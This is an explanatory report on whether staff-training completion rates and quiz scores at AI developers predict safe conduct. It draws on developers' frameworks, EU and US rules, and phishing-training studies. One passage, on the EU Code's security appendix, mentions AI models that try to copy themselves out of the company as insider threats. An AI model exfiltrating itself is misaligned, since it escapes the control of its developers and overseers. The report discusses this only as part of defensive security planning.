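# Do compliance training metrics predict safe behaviour inside AI developers?

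## What AI developers record about training, and who relies on it

Compliance training teaches staff the laws, standards and internal rules that govern their work. It usually covers information security, bribery, harassment, data protection and workplace safety. Most of it now comes as short online courses that staff repeat every year or so, often with a quiz at the end. Companies that build advanced AI models run these courses too, but their staff can do more damage than most. An engineer who falls for a scam email may expose a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. A thief could use them to run the model on other machines. A researcher who keeps quiet about a worrying test result may help a dangerous model reach the public.

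A company can easily report how many people took its courses and how they scored. Compliance heads, board members, auditors and regulators want to know whether staff will act safely, which is harder to establish. The figures help with that only if they predict conduct, meaning what people do at work rather than what they know, say or intend.

### How a course becomes a figure

A learning management system is the software that runs these courses. It holds a list of employees, usually copied from the personnel database, and rules for who takes which course and when. The rules might require every new hire to take the security course within thirty days, and everyone with access to model weights to take a further one each year. The system sends each person a link and a deadline. When someone reaches the end of a course, the system receives a status, a date and, if there is a quiz, a mark.

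The completion rate is the share of staff assigned a course who are recorded as finishing it on time. The test score is the result of the course's quiz or exam. Both measures depend on how the course and the training system are set up. Course designers decide what counts as finishing, and opening the last page is often enough. The system's administrators decide which staff count as assigned.

Suppose a company assigns a course to 1,000 people. By the deadline 950 have finished, another 30 finish in the following month, and 20 never do because they are on leave or ignore the reminders. The completion rate at the deadline is 95%. From the same log, the company can report 98% if it counts the latecomers, and 100% if it also removes the remaining 20 from the list. Test scores also depend on what the company counts. If staff can retake a quiz until they reach a pass mark of 80%, and the system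 keeps only the last attempt, everyone who finished the course will have a recorded score of at least 80%, however little they understood the first time.

Companies keep these records partly as legal proof. After an employee breaks a rule, the employer wants to show that the employee had learned the rule and that the company had tried to prevent the breach. Companies also need the records for certification. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, includes a control on awareness training, and an auditor who checks that control will usually ask for the training records of a sample of staff. Managers also use the completion rate because it is easier to work with than most other figures about staff and safety. It costs almost nothing to collect, managers can compare it between teams, and a compliance head who sends enough reminders can raise it close to 100% within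 weeks.

### Safety culture and safety climate

Readers of such figures often hope to learn about safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. The term spread from the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Developers with different safety cultures can have identical completion rates. Two AI developers might both report that 98% of staff finished the safety course, but managers at one thank an engineer who delays a launch over an unexplained test result, while managers at the other pass over an engineer who does the same for promotion.

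Safety climate is how much staff think safety counts at their workplace, as measured by a survey. Staff might be asked, for example, whether their manager would support them if they delayed a release. Their answers describe what they believe at the time of the survey, and those beliefs can be wrong. Staff may believe that managers welcome bad news because nobody has yet reported any to them.

### What the developers publish

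Statements about staff training would most naturally appear in a developer's safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The common elements include the capabilities that call for new precautions, the protection of model weights, and safeguards on models in use, with only peripheral mention of staff.

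OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) contains the clearest statement about training, in a table of security measures. To counter insider threats, OpenAI writes that its personnel, including contractors, are "screened and subject to regular training". The same entry also lists other measures, including monitoring for unusual activity and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a running model can reach. OpenAI does not give the content or frequency of the training, a completion rate, a test score, or any evidence that trained staff behave differently.

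That vague phrase has some legal weight. OpenAI wrote the document to serve as its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's rules. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that a large developer is bound by the security practices it announces and faces a fine of up to one million dollars for each failure to comply with its own framework. If OpenAI had to show that it kept its word on regular training, a log showing that the training was completed would be the obvious evidence, and perhaps sufficient, since OpenAI has made no promise about what the training achieves.

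Anthropic was more specific in a May 2025 report on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The report reprinted a more basic security standard, under which "mandatory periodic infosec training educates all employees on secure practices" and fosters a "security mindset". This is a claim about the training's effect, but the report's security chapter gives no measurement to support it. Anthropic was willing to publish a figure about its staff where it had set a target. The same chapter reports that 5.2% of employees worked in security, compared with the 5 to 10% Anthropic had expected to need.

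Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained the standard. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no commitment on staff training in its governance section. The section does commit the company to letting staff report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, and to giving the board quarterly updates on those reports, whether or not they are substantiated. About once a year, an outside party will also check whether the company followed its main procedures, in a review that will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic's transparency page, updated the same month, describes three channels through which employees can raise safety concerns but gives no training figures. The company covers its obligations under SB 53 in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced shortly before the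 law took effect in January 2026.

xAI has published even less about staff training. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June does not mention it, only "personnel safeguards" and "employee escalation", the latter as one way the company may learn of an incident. xAI bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US government standard with a section on awareness and training, so its staff presumably take some kind of course. Its December 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) had more on culture. It allowed employees to report departures from the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and gave safety culture as an example of what a review after an incident might examine. The 2026 version keeps the review but drops the example, and it mentions anonymous channels only as a possible part of monitoring models after release. The older version also listed an employee survey among the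 things xAI might publish, but the survey was about expected advances in AI, not safety at work.

In these documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish no completion rates, test scores or evidence that training changes what staff do. They very likely have completion rates and test scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have ISO 27001 certificates, and all three companies cite SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor examines how a company's controls worked over several months. Customers who trust these certificates or reports are therefore relying indirectly on training records they will probably never see. This may not be true of Google DeepMind and Meta.

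### What the European rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

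The safety and security chapter (Future of Life Institute web copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*) applies to the developers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", which is similar to safety culture, and the measure gives seven examples of indicators. The right-hand column below is an interpretation and suggests what a company might show an auditor for each indicator.

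| Example indicator in Measure 8.3 | What a company might show |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly communicating the safety framework to staff | Leaders' messages and briefings |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about severe risks | Records of objections and of what followed |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment | Pay rules and reporting lines |
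| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Survey results |
| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports | Numbers of reports and their outcomes |
| The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and keeps the policy easy to find | Dated notices and a published policy |
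| The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks | What later happened to those who reported |

None of the seven indicators is a training completion rate or a test score. The survey indicator is the closest to a test, since it covers whether staff understand the framework, but the survey is anonymous and also asks how comfortable staff are raising concerns, which has no right answer. The yearly notice about whistleblowing is the closest to a completion rate, because a company can meet it by sending everyone a message and keeping the log. The list is therefore not limited to evidence of how people behave. The seven are also only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could offer a completion rate as an eighth if it explained how the rate relates to culture.

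Training does appear elsewhere in the chapter, in an appendix on security, which has signatories train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The appendix counts as insiders not only disgruntled employees and industrial spies but also AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company, so the training has to cover a threat that an ordinary security course would not. The appendix also specifies "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check whether the protections against insider threats work. The drafters evidently did not think that providing training was enough to show this.

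Two other passages fit this pattern. To counter scam emails and similar tricks, the appendix specifies filters on incoming mail and doesn't mention a training course. For people who test models for dangerous capabilities, the chapter suggests qualifications based on what they have already done: a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work.

Article 4 of the AI Act imposes a broader duty. Since February 2025, it has required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures towards a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, but it sets no completion rate or pass mark. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy, so a compliance head should check the wording in force before basing a training programme on Article 4.

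### What the American laws ask for

California's SB 53 addresses staff through rules on reporting. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Stricter duties apply to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

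A large developer must give employees who work on risk assessment or management a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. They can report a breach of the Act, or a catastrophic risk that seriously and specifically endangers the public, even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they act in good faith. The company must then update the employee every month on the investigation and any action taken. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for taking such information, with reasonable cause, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must also give these employees clear notice of their rights. An older, more general law protects other staff in California who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a statute, including SB 53.

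Kodama and Chen list no duty to train staff among these provisions. The notice of rights is the only provision a company could prove it had met with the kind of record it keeps for courses: a name, a date and a ticked box. The monthly updates are a different kind of record, because they exist only if someone has raised a concern and someone else has looked into it.

New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar to California's law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and must publish more detailed frameworks. As of January 2026, Kodama and Chen gave its start date as January 1, 2027.

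### The inference from 98%

An AI developer under one or more of these regimes might tell its board or a regulator that it has trained 98% of its staff. This means that its learning system has a completion record for 98 of every 100 people on its list, under the company's own rules about what counts as completion and who belongs on the list. It also suggests that the company can assign everyone a task and chase those who ignore it, which is worth something. But the board and the regulator want to know whether an engineer will report a colleague's odd request for access to model weights, and whether a researcher will refuse to skip a safety test the night before a launch. What, if anything, can they conclude about that from the 98%?

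## How to tell whether a metric predicts conduct

Nobody can draw conclusions from the 98% figure without first specifying what it should predict. "Safe behaviour" is too vague to check. Work psychologists use the word "criterion" for the specific, recorded conduct or outcome that an indicator is meant to predict. For one engineer, the criterion might be whether they report, within a day, a colleague's odd request for access to model weights. For a whole company, it might be how many people break a security rule in a year.

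Predictive validity is how well an indicator forecasts an outcome measured later. For hiring tests, the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) describes it as a statistical relationship between the test and a measure of job performance. An employer can look for this relationship by testing people and waiting to see how they perform, or by testing current staff and checking their performance at about the same time. An AI developer could use the first method with records it probably already has, by comparing January quiz scores with records of who broke a rule between February and December.

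A badly chosen criterion will make the result misleading. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists several ways a criterion can be flawed, two of which apply here. A criterion is deficient if it leaves out something that belongs in it. A count of recorded violations leaves out every violation that nobody noticed, so an engineer who quietly copies confidential files to a personal laptop counts as well behaved. A criterion is contaminated if something irrelevant affects it. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who rates someone's decisions after learning that the person came top in a reasoning test. A security team could make the same mistake by watching people who finish their training late more closely than everyone else. It would catch more violations among them even if they behaved no worse.

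### Prediction, cause and comparison

People who say that training "works" may mean that trained people behave better than untrained people (prediction), that training makes people behave better (cause), or that companies that train more of their staff behave better (comparison). These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the other two are false.

Course completion can predict conduct even if the course doesn't change it. If careful people finish a worthless course and careless people often don't, those who finish will break fewer rules, and a manager could use the completion log to guess who is likely to break one. Making the others finish would not prevent any violations. But if completion rates at different companies depend mostly on how many reminders the compliance head sends, the companies with the highest rates will be no safer than the rest.

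A course can reduce violations even if the staff who take it are more likely to break rules than those who don't. This could happen if companies trained only people who had already broken a rule. If 10% of them would break another within a year without the course, and 5% would with it, the course would halve their risk. But if everyone else had a 2% risk, trained staff would still be two and a half times as likely as untrained staff to break a rule. The companies that trained the most people would also tend to have the most violations, because they had the most offenders to begin with.

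A metric can also be useful only for comparing companies. Suppose managers at company A take rules seriously, and 99% of staff finish the course and 1% break a security rule. Managers at company B don't, and 80% finish and 4% break a rule. A regulator who ranks the two companies by completion rate will get the right order. But if people who skipped the course behave exactly like colleagues at the same company who took it, because conduct depends on the manager, then the completion log doesn't help predict which employees will break a rule, and the course has no effect.

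A security team deciding who may handle model weights needs to know whether the metric predicts how individuals will behave. A compliance head deciding whether to renew a course needs to know whether the course causes safer behaviour. A regulator with figures from six developers needs to know whether developers with better figures also behave more safely, which even an excellent study of individuals inside one developer would not show.

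### Forty violations among 2,000 staff

Even where trained people behave better, a completion rate near 100% can be almost useless as a predictor. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, of whom 1,960 (98%) complete the security course and 40 do not. Over the following year, 40 people break a security rule, and non-completers are three times as likely as completers to do so. Despite that large difference, about 38 of the 40 rule-breakers would have completed the course.

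Call a completer's risk *p*, so that a non-completer's risk is 3*p*. The violations have to add up to 40:

1,960*p* + (40 × 3*p*) = 2,080*p* = 40

So *p* is 40/2,080, or about 1.9%, and a non-completer's risk is about 5.8%. Multiplying each risk by the number of people gives the expected counts. (They are averages, hence the fractions of a person.)

| | Broke the rule | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
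| Completed the course | 37.7 | 1,922.3 | 1,960 |
| Did not complete it | 2.3 | 37.7 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

About 94% of the violations come from people who completed the course. A security team that investigated all 40 non-completers would find two or three of the rule-breakers and miss the other 37 or 38. About 38 of the people it investigated would have done nothing wrong except skip the course.

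The correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. For two yes-or-no facts, it is the difference between the share of people for whom both are true and the share expected by chance, divided by a term for how much each fact varies. Here 2.3 of 2,000 people both skipped the course and broke the rule, a share of 0.00115. The share expected by chance is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Each fact is true of 2% of staff, so the divisor is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The correlation is therefore (0.00115 − 0.0004) / 0.0196, or about 0.04.

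The correlation is so low partly because of range restriction, the loss of predictive power when nearly everyone has the same value on an indicator. If only half the staff had completed the course, with the same 40 violations and the same threefold risk, the correlation would be 0.07. The other reason is the low base rate, which is how often violations happen in the whole group. Only 2% of staff break the rule, so the great majority of non-completers don't break it either. If 400 people broke it instead of 40, the correlation at 98% completion would be 0.13. With both changes, it would be 0.25.

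The threefold risk is the same in all four versions, so a low correlation does not prove that the difference between completers and non-completers is trivial. If a precaution takes little effort, such as withholding access to model weights until someone has finished the course, a threefold risk could easily justify it. But the 98% completion rate gives the board no basis for predicting how the 1,960 completers will behave.

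The company also gains little by pushing for 100% completion. Even if the course causes the whole difference in risk, getting the last 40 people to finish would lower their risk from 5.8% to 1.9% and reduce the company's expected violations from 40 a year to about 38.5. Chance alone will often move a yearly count of that size by six or more in either direction.

The low correlation describes the indicator as the company uses it. The correlation might be higher if completion varied more, but a company with 98% completion will go on using the figure at about 98%, so it has little reason to correct for this range restriction. Researchers on hiring tests have a better reason to make this correction, and often do. They can usually study only the people an employer hired, whose scores vary less than those of all the applicants, but the employer will use the test on all the applicants. Even so,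 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in a follow-up to their 2022 reanalysis of this research, argue that their field had often corrected by too much. For tests of cognitive ability, their estimate of validity was 0.20 lower than the standard one. They recommend making no correction without a sound basis for estimating the restriction.

### Careful people and careless people

The example so far doesn't explain why non-completers break the rule more often. The course might have taught the completers something, or some other factor might affect both the indicator and the criterion (confounding).

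For example, suppose 400 of the same 2,000 people are careless, each with a 6% chance of breaking the rule in a year, and the other 1,600 are careful, each with a 1% chance. That gives 24 + 16 = 40 expected violations, as before. Suppose the course has no effect on anyone, but careless people are more likely to miss the deadline, so the 40 non-completers include 38 careless people and two careful ones. Their expected violations are (38 × 6%) + (2 × 1%) = 2.3. These results almost exactly match the table above, including the threefold difference in risk, even though the course has no effect.

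Someone who only wants to predict violations may not care why the metric predicts them, but the reason matters once the company acts on the prediction. If it sends the 38 careless people reminders until they finish the training, the completion rate reaches 100%, but the company can still expect 40 violations. The log also no longer helps predict who will commit them, because careless people now have the same record as everyone else.

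Confounding can also make a good course look bad. Companies often send people to extra training because they failed an audit or a test or broke a rule, and those people then have worse records than colleagues who were never sent. Differences in access have a similar effect. Engineers who work with model weights probably take more security courses than the finance team, but they also have more chances to break a rule about model weights. Comparing the two groups could therefore wrongly suggest that the courses cause breaches.

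Statistical adjustment helps if the company has recorded the other factor. It will have records of who has access to what, but probably not of who is careless. Choosing at random who gets the training, or who gets it first, is more reliable, and researchers have done this in trials with fake scam emails.

### From the quiz to the job

Test scores at least vary more than completion rates, if the company keeps the scores from first attempts. Training measures are usually classified using a four-level scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick set out in 1959 and 1960. Reaction is whether trainees liked the course. Learning is what they know or can do afterwards. Behaviour is what they do differently at work, and results are what the organisation gains, such as higher productivity or fewer accidents. A quiz measures learning, whereas conduct belongs to the behaviour level. A completion rate does not measure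 even reaction, since someone can finish a course without liking it or learning anything from it.

Trainers have often hoped that a good score at a low level of evaluation implies a good score at a higher one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998), the full report of a study that first appeared in 1997, tested this by pooling 111 correlations from 34 studies of training. The table gives the average correlation between each early measure and later behaviour on the job.

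| Measure | Correlation with behaviour on the job | Correlations pooled |
|---|---|---|
| How much trainees liked the course | 0.07 | 6 |
| How useful they thought it would be | 0.18 | 3 |
| Knowledge straight after the course | 0.11 | 16 |
| Knowledge some time later | 0.08 | 4 |
| Skill shown during training, for instance in a role play | 0.18 | 7 |

The ordinary end-of-course quiz is in the third row. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 54 of every 100 people with above-average scores will also be above average in conduct, compared with 50 if scores and conduct were unrelated.

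It's a little surprising that asking people whether a course was useful predicted their behaviour at least as well as testing them on it. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees take into account the workplace they are going back to. A researcher who knows that their manager will never allow time for the new safety checks may get full marks on the quiz and still call the course useless. The finding rests on only three correlations, so it is little more than a lead to follow up.

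The figures may also be low because a quiz covers one subject while the measure of behaviour covers another, or the job in general. The average correlation was 0.16 where both measures closely matched the course content and 0.04 where one of them did not. Many of the poorly matched measures were reactions, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A quiz on how to report a suspicious request should therefore predict behaviour better when the behaviour measured is reporting such requests, but 0.16 is still a weak correlation. There were too few studies of the fourth level, results, to draw a useful conclusion.

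In hiring, Sackett and colleagues put tests of job knowledge among the best predictors of job performance, along with structured interviews and samples of the actual work. One likely reason this doesn't carry over to compliance quizzes is that a hiring test separates people who have learned a trade from people who haven't, while a compliance quiz comes just after everyone has sat through the same slides, and often allows retakes. Also, knowing how to do a job is a large part of doing it well, but someone who skips a safety test the night before a launch probably knows the rule.

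Training can improve behaviour even when quiz scores don't predict it. *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, a 2003 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, found that training improved behaviour by 0.62 standard deviations on average, across 122 results and more than 15,000 people. At that size, the average person with training does better than about 73% of people without it. This is compatible with the weak correlations in the table, because a course could improve everyone's conduct by roughly the same amount without its quiz scores predicting who behaves best afterwards. A compliance head could have good reason to run such a course even if there were no reason to report the scores.

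It is doubtful how far that average applies to a compulsory online course on security rules, because it pools many kinds of workplace training, including training in skills that people need to do their jobs at all. The effects in the 2003 analysis were also substantially smaller for later behaviour than for learning, as Grossman and Salas (2011) note.

Psychologists call this step from course to job the transfer of training. A 2010 meta-analysis by Blume and colleagues is the standard work on it, and QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022) summarises its main findings and later ones for managers in child welfare. People who know more after a course transfer more of it to the job, as do people who are conscientious and people whose supervisors and colleagues support them. Conscientiousness would also help someone finish a course before the deadline, which makes the careless 400 in the example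 above more plausible. QIC-WD also reports that most studies measure transfer by asking trainees about it. Trainees have an obvious reason to say they follow their training, especially at a company that might discipline them.

The same summary distinguishes what people *can* transfer when prompted to do their best from what they *will* transfer over months of ordinary work, when they don't think anyone is assessing them. A quiz measures almost only what people can transfer, but the board's question about the engineer and the odd request is about what they will transfer at work.

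The most recent large study, *The Transfer of Teacher Training to Inclusive Classroom Practice* (Donath, Lüke and colleagues, 2025), pooled 228 studies of training for teachers whose classes include children with special needs. Teaching practice correlated more strongly with willingness to change (0.39) than with having had the training (0.27) or with knowledge (0.18). Willingness to change was almost unrelated to knowledge (0.06). A model in which training leads to knowledge and knowledge leads to practice fitted the data badly.

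These correlations are higher than those from the 1990s, but the studies behind them are mostly poor. About half measured teachers only once, with no measurement before the training, and only about a quarter assigned teachers to groups randomly or similarly. Donath and colleagues found that weaker studies reported larger effects. The figure for willingness rests on only 13 samples. Teachers adopting a new method are also in a fairly different situation from engineers who must not share a password. Still, these studies agree with the older work that knowledge is weakly correlated with conduct, and that something a quiz doesn't measure seems to matter more.

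### What completion records can show

Completion records are useful even if they don't predict who will break a rule, mainly because they show that the company told its staff what the rule was. Some rules are common sense, but nobody can guess which address takes reports of a suspicious request, or which test results they must pass on before a launch. If a third of the safety team has no record of being told these things, the company has a problem whether or not completion correlates with conduct. A low completion rate can therefore reveal a problem, although a high one provides little information.

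The distribution of non-completers across teams may also be more informative than the overall completion rate. Suppose the company with 2,000 staff has 40 teams of 50 people, and 40 people haven't completed the training. The completion rate is 98% however they are distributed. If there is one in each team, they are probably people on leave or people who ignore email. But if 25 are in a single team, half of its members, and the other 15 are spread across the remaining teams, someone should ask that team's manager whether they have told people to skip the training or other requirements.

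That is a guess about managers, and a company would have to check it against what their teams later do. Comparing teams does avoid some of the range restriction, since their rates can differ a great deal inside a company whose overall rate is 98%. The company would need to save the figures as they stood at the first deadline, before the reminders went out, because a month later every team may be at 100%, even if its manager thinks the rules are a waste of time.

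## Security awareness training and phishing tests

Phishing messages pose as coming from a trustworthy sender to get someone to click a harmful link, open a harmful file or hand over a password. Employers train staff to spot them, and many also run simulated phishing tests, in which they send imitation phishing emails and record who clicks and who reports them. Researchers can use these records to see how thousands of people who have also taken a course respond during ordinary work. Some employers have randomly chosen who got the training, so these tests provide the most direct evidence available on whether security training changes what people do.

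### Recent training and later clicks

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of the completion rate. It followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, through eight months of simulated phishing emails in 2023. Every employee has to take an annual online security course, which has videos and quizzes and strongly emphasises phishing. The personnel system assigns the course again 365 days after the employee last finished it. Because employees had joined at different times of year, in any given month some had just finished the course, others had finished it many months before, and about 16% were overdue.

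People who had recently taken the course did not click less than those who had taken it longer ago. Each further 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998 (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000), after adjusting for which email someone received, when they received it and how often they had clicked before. The odds are the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking, and the figure would be above 1 if the course had protected people at first and then worn off. Over a year, the figure compounds to about 0.98, so people with year-old training had, if anything, very slightly lower odds of clicking than people who had just finished. Overdue staff also clicked about as often as those who had completed the course within the past month.

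A completion rate measures how many people finish training on time, but here, whether someone had finished on time did not help predict whether they would click on a phishing link. Range restriction is a poor explanation for this result, since about one person in six was overdue.

Ho and colleagues could only compare staff whose training was recent with staff whose training was overdue, because nobody at UC San Diego Health can opt out of the course and so there was no untrained group. If new hires learned something in their first weeks and never forgot it, both groups would click on phishing links equally often and the course would still be worth running. Ho and colleagues think this is unlikely, because in earlier studies people's gains on security quizzes disappeared after four or five months, or in one case after a month. Those studies tested quiz performance, so a lasting effect on behaviour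 remains possible. This limitation matters less when interpreting completion rates at an established AI developer, because nearly everyone there will have taken the security course at some point and the rate mostly reflects who completed it on time.

An earlier study by Back and Guerette, of 2,000 employees at an American research university, compared people who had completed awareness training with people who hadn't. Those who had completed it were more likely to click in the phishing test. Ho and colleagues point out that the groups were not truly random and that up to six months may have passed between the course and the test. The study is therefore weak evidence that the course did harm, but better evidence against assuming that a completion record predicts caution.

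### Training shown after a click

Many employers also show people who click a link in a test email a page explaining their mistake, a practice called embedded training. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned its employees to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page with either general advice or advice about that particular email, presented as either text or interactive questions. Everyone received one fake email a month, and the order of the emails varied within each group so that the effect of an easy email would not be mistaken for learning.

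Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, a small effect compared with the differences between emails. The table shows some of the ten emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
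| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The 1.7 points measure the programme's effect on a whole group, including the many members who had never seen a training page because they had not yet clicked on anything. A training page could help someone who reads it more than that figure suggests, but hardly anyone read one. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people pressed the button to complete the training in only 24% of sessions.

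That button could serve as an indicator, and Ho and colleagues checked how it related to later clicks in phishing tests. People who had completed at least one interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people in the same groups who hadn't. For the pages of text, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds, partly because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several sessions. Ho and colleagues lean towards thinking that the interactive questions taught something, because if careful people were simply more likely to finish, finishing a page of text should also have predicted fewer clicks. But answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to a button, so completing the interactive version may have been a better sign of conscientiousness. Either way, if a company reported "training sessions completed" without the format,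 readers couldn't tell whether a higher number predicted more clicks or fewer.

A larger experiment found worse results for this sort of training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month study of 14,733 employees at a company whose business ranges from logistics to finance. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails, and a randomly chosen half saw an optional training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The gap was wider for what the researchers call dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, with 2,730 against 2,155.

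Training may have made people worse at resisting phishing by making them feel protected. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the training page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited answered the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but not established. In the same experiment, people whose fake emails carried a short warning at the top clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for an equally large group who saw no warning. However, the company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so some people may have learned that a warning meant a test.

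Some of the same researchers later tried to find out which part of embedded training makes it effective when it works. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. One group saw a training page after entering a password. Another group saw no training page but got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group got no feedback.

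Of the people who had failed at least once, 7.9% of those in the control group failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those shown the training page and 1.5% of those sent the warning email. The training and warning groups did not differ significantly in how often people gave up their passwords, even though the warning email contained no lesson. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. They never tested a plain reminder, because their warning email also contained a threat and was copied to the employee's manager. Their interviews with 25 employees are consistent with the conclusion, though, since most had skipped the training content and the few who read it felt they knew it already. One interviewee had been "100% sure with both emails that it was a bad email" and opened them anyway.

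Compulsory training didn't help the people who failed twice, either. If people fall for phishing mostly because they aren't paying attention, a course that explains the warning signs again doesn't address the main cause, and a quiz on those signs doesn't measure it.

### The case for training

Two studies look more favourable. In the first, *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents*, Kweon, Lee and colleagues (2021) analysed figures from 7,089 Korean organisations and found that those with more security training had fewer security incidents. Incidents are a better measure than clicks on fake emails, because incidents are what a company wants to avoid. But the training was not randomly assigned, and organisations that train more probably also spend more on software, specialists and backups, which could also explain the difference (confounding).

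Asia Business Daily reported that the infection rate in the Korean government's phishing drills was 3.6% at companies that had taken part before and 8.0% at newcomers. These figures have the same weakness, because the drills may have taught the returning companies something, or companies that volunteer for a second drill may have been more careful from the start.

Training hours might still help a regulator rank developers. Kweon and colleagues looked at the time spent on training, the number of people trained and the use of outside trainers. But a completion rate doesn't measure time spent on training, because a developer can reach 98% with a course of twenty minutes or two days.

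The second study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European company through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before going back to work. Employees clicked on 8.5% of the fake emails in January, and the rate had settled at about 4.2% by the last quarter.

There was no untrained control group, so nobody can tell how much of that fall would have happened anyway. The emails changed over the year, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. Many staff were on leave in the summer. People may also have become warier because they knew another test was coming. The fall could still be partly real learning, and compulsory courses are a reasonable thing to try after voluntary ones failed.

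Tóth and colleagues also write that people who got the training were 70% less likely to repeat an unsafe action. But they found only that about 70% of those who fell for one email did not fall for another, which could happen without any training. If someone has a 5% chance of falling for any given email and falls for the fifth of ten, their chance of avoiding the remaining five is 77% (0.95 to the fifth power), even if they learn nothing. In the first experiment by Lain and colleagues, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again, although half of the participants had received no training.

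The same study has more direct evidence on test scores. New hires had to score at least eight out of ten on a security quiz before they could use the company's systems. At the times of year when many of them arrived, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those who fell for the fake emails, so they were at least three times as likely as their colleagues to be fooled. They had passed the quiz most recently, but they were also new and couldn't yet know what a normal email from the personnel department looked like.

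### Why better quiz results don't settle it

Many laboratory studies find that security training works. Typically, students or other volunteers take a quiz or sort emails into real and fake, receive training, and then do better on a second round. There is little reason to doubt these results, which show that people can learn to recognise a phishing email when asked to look for one.

At work, nobody asks employees whether a message is fake, and they come across phishing emails while busy with other tasks. Volunteers also spend longer on the training. In one laboratory study that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on it, while at UC San Diego Health more than three-quarters of sessions lasted less than a minute. Training can therefore produce a real gain on a quiz without changing the click rate. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated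 the field research at an American financial technology firm and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

### How the choice of email moves the click rate

Companies often treat the click rate itself as the indicator. Sutter (2022) describes how they use results from repeated tests to track progress and compare groups of staff. But the click rate depends heavily on which email the company sends. Across all the groups at UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients clicked in an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked in one about vacation policy. A compliance head who sent the vacation email in spring and the password email in autumn could report a 94% fall in clicks even if no one had learned anything. An email's general subject doesn't show how difficult the test is, since only 7.6% clicked in the email about benefits enrolment, which also concerned staff entitlements.

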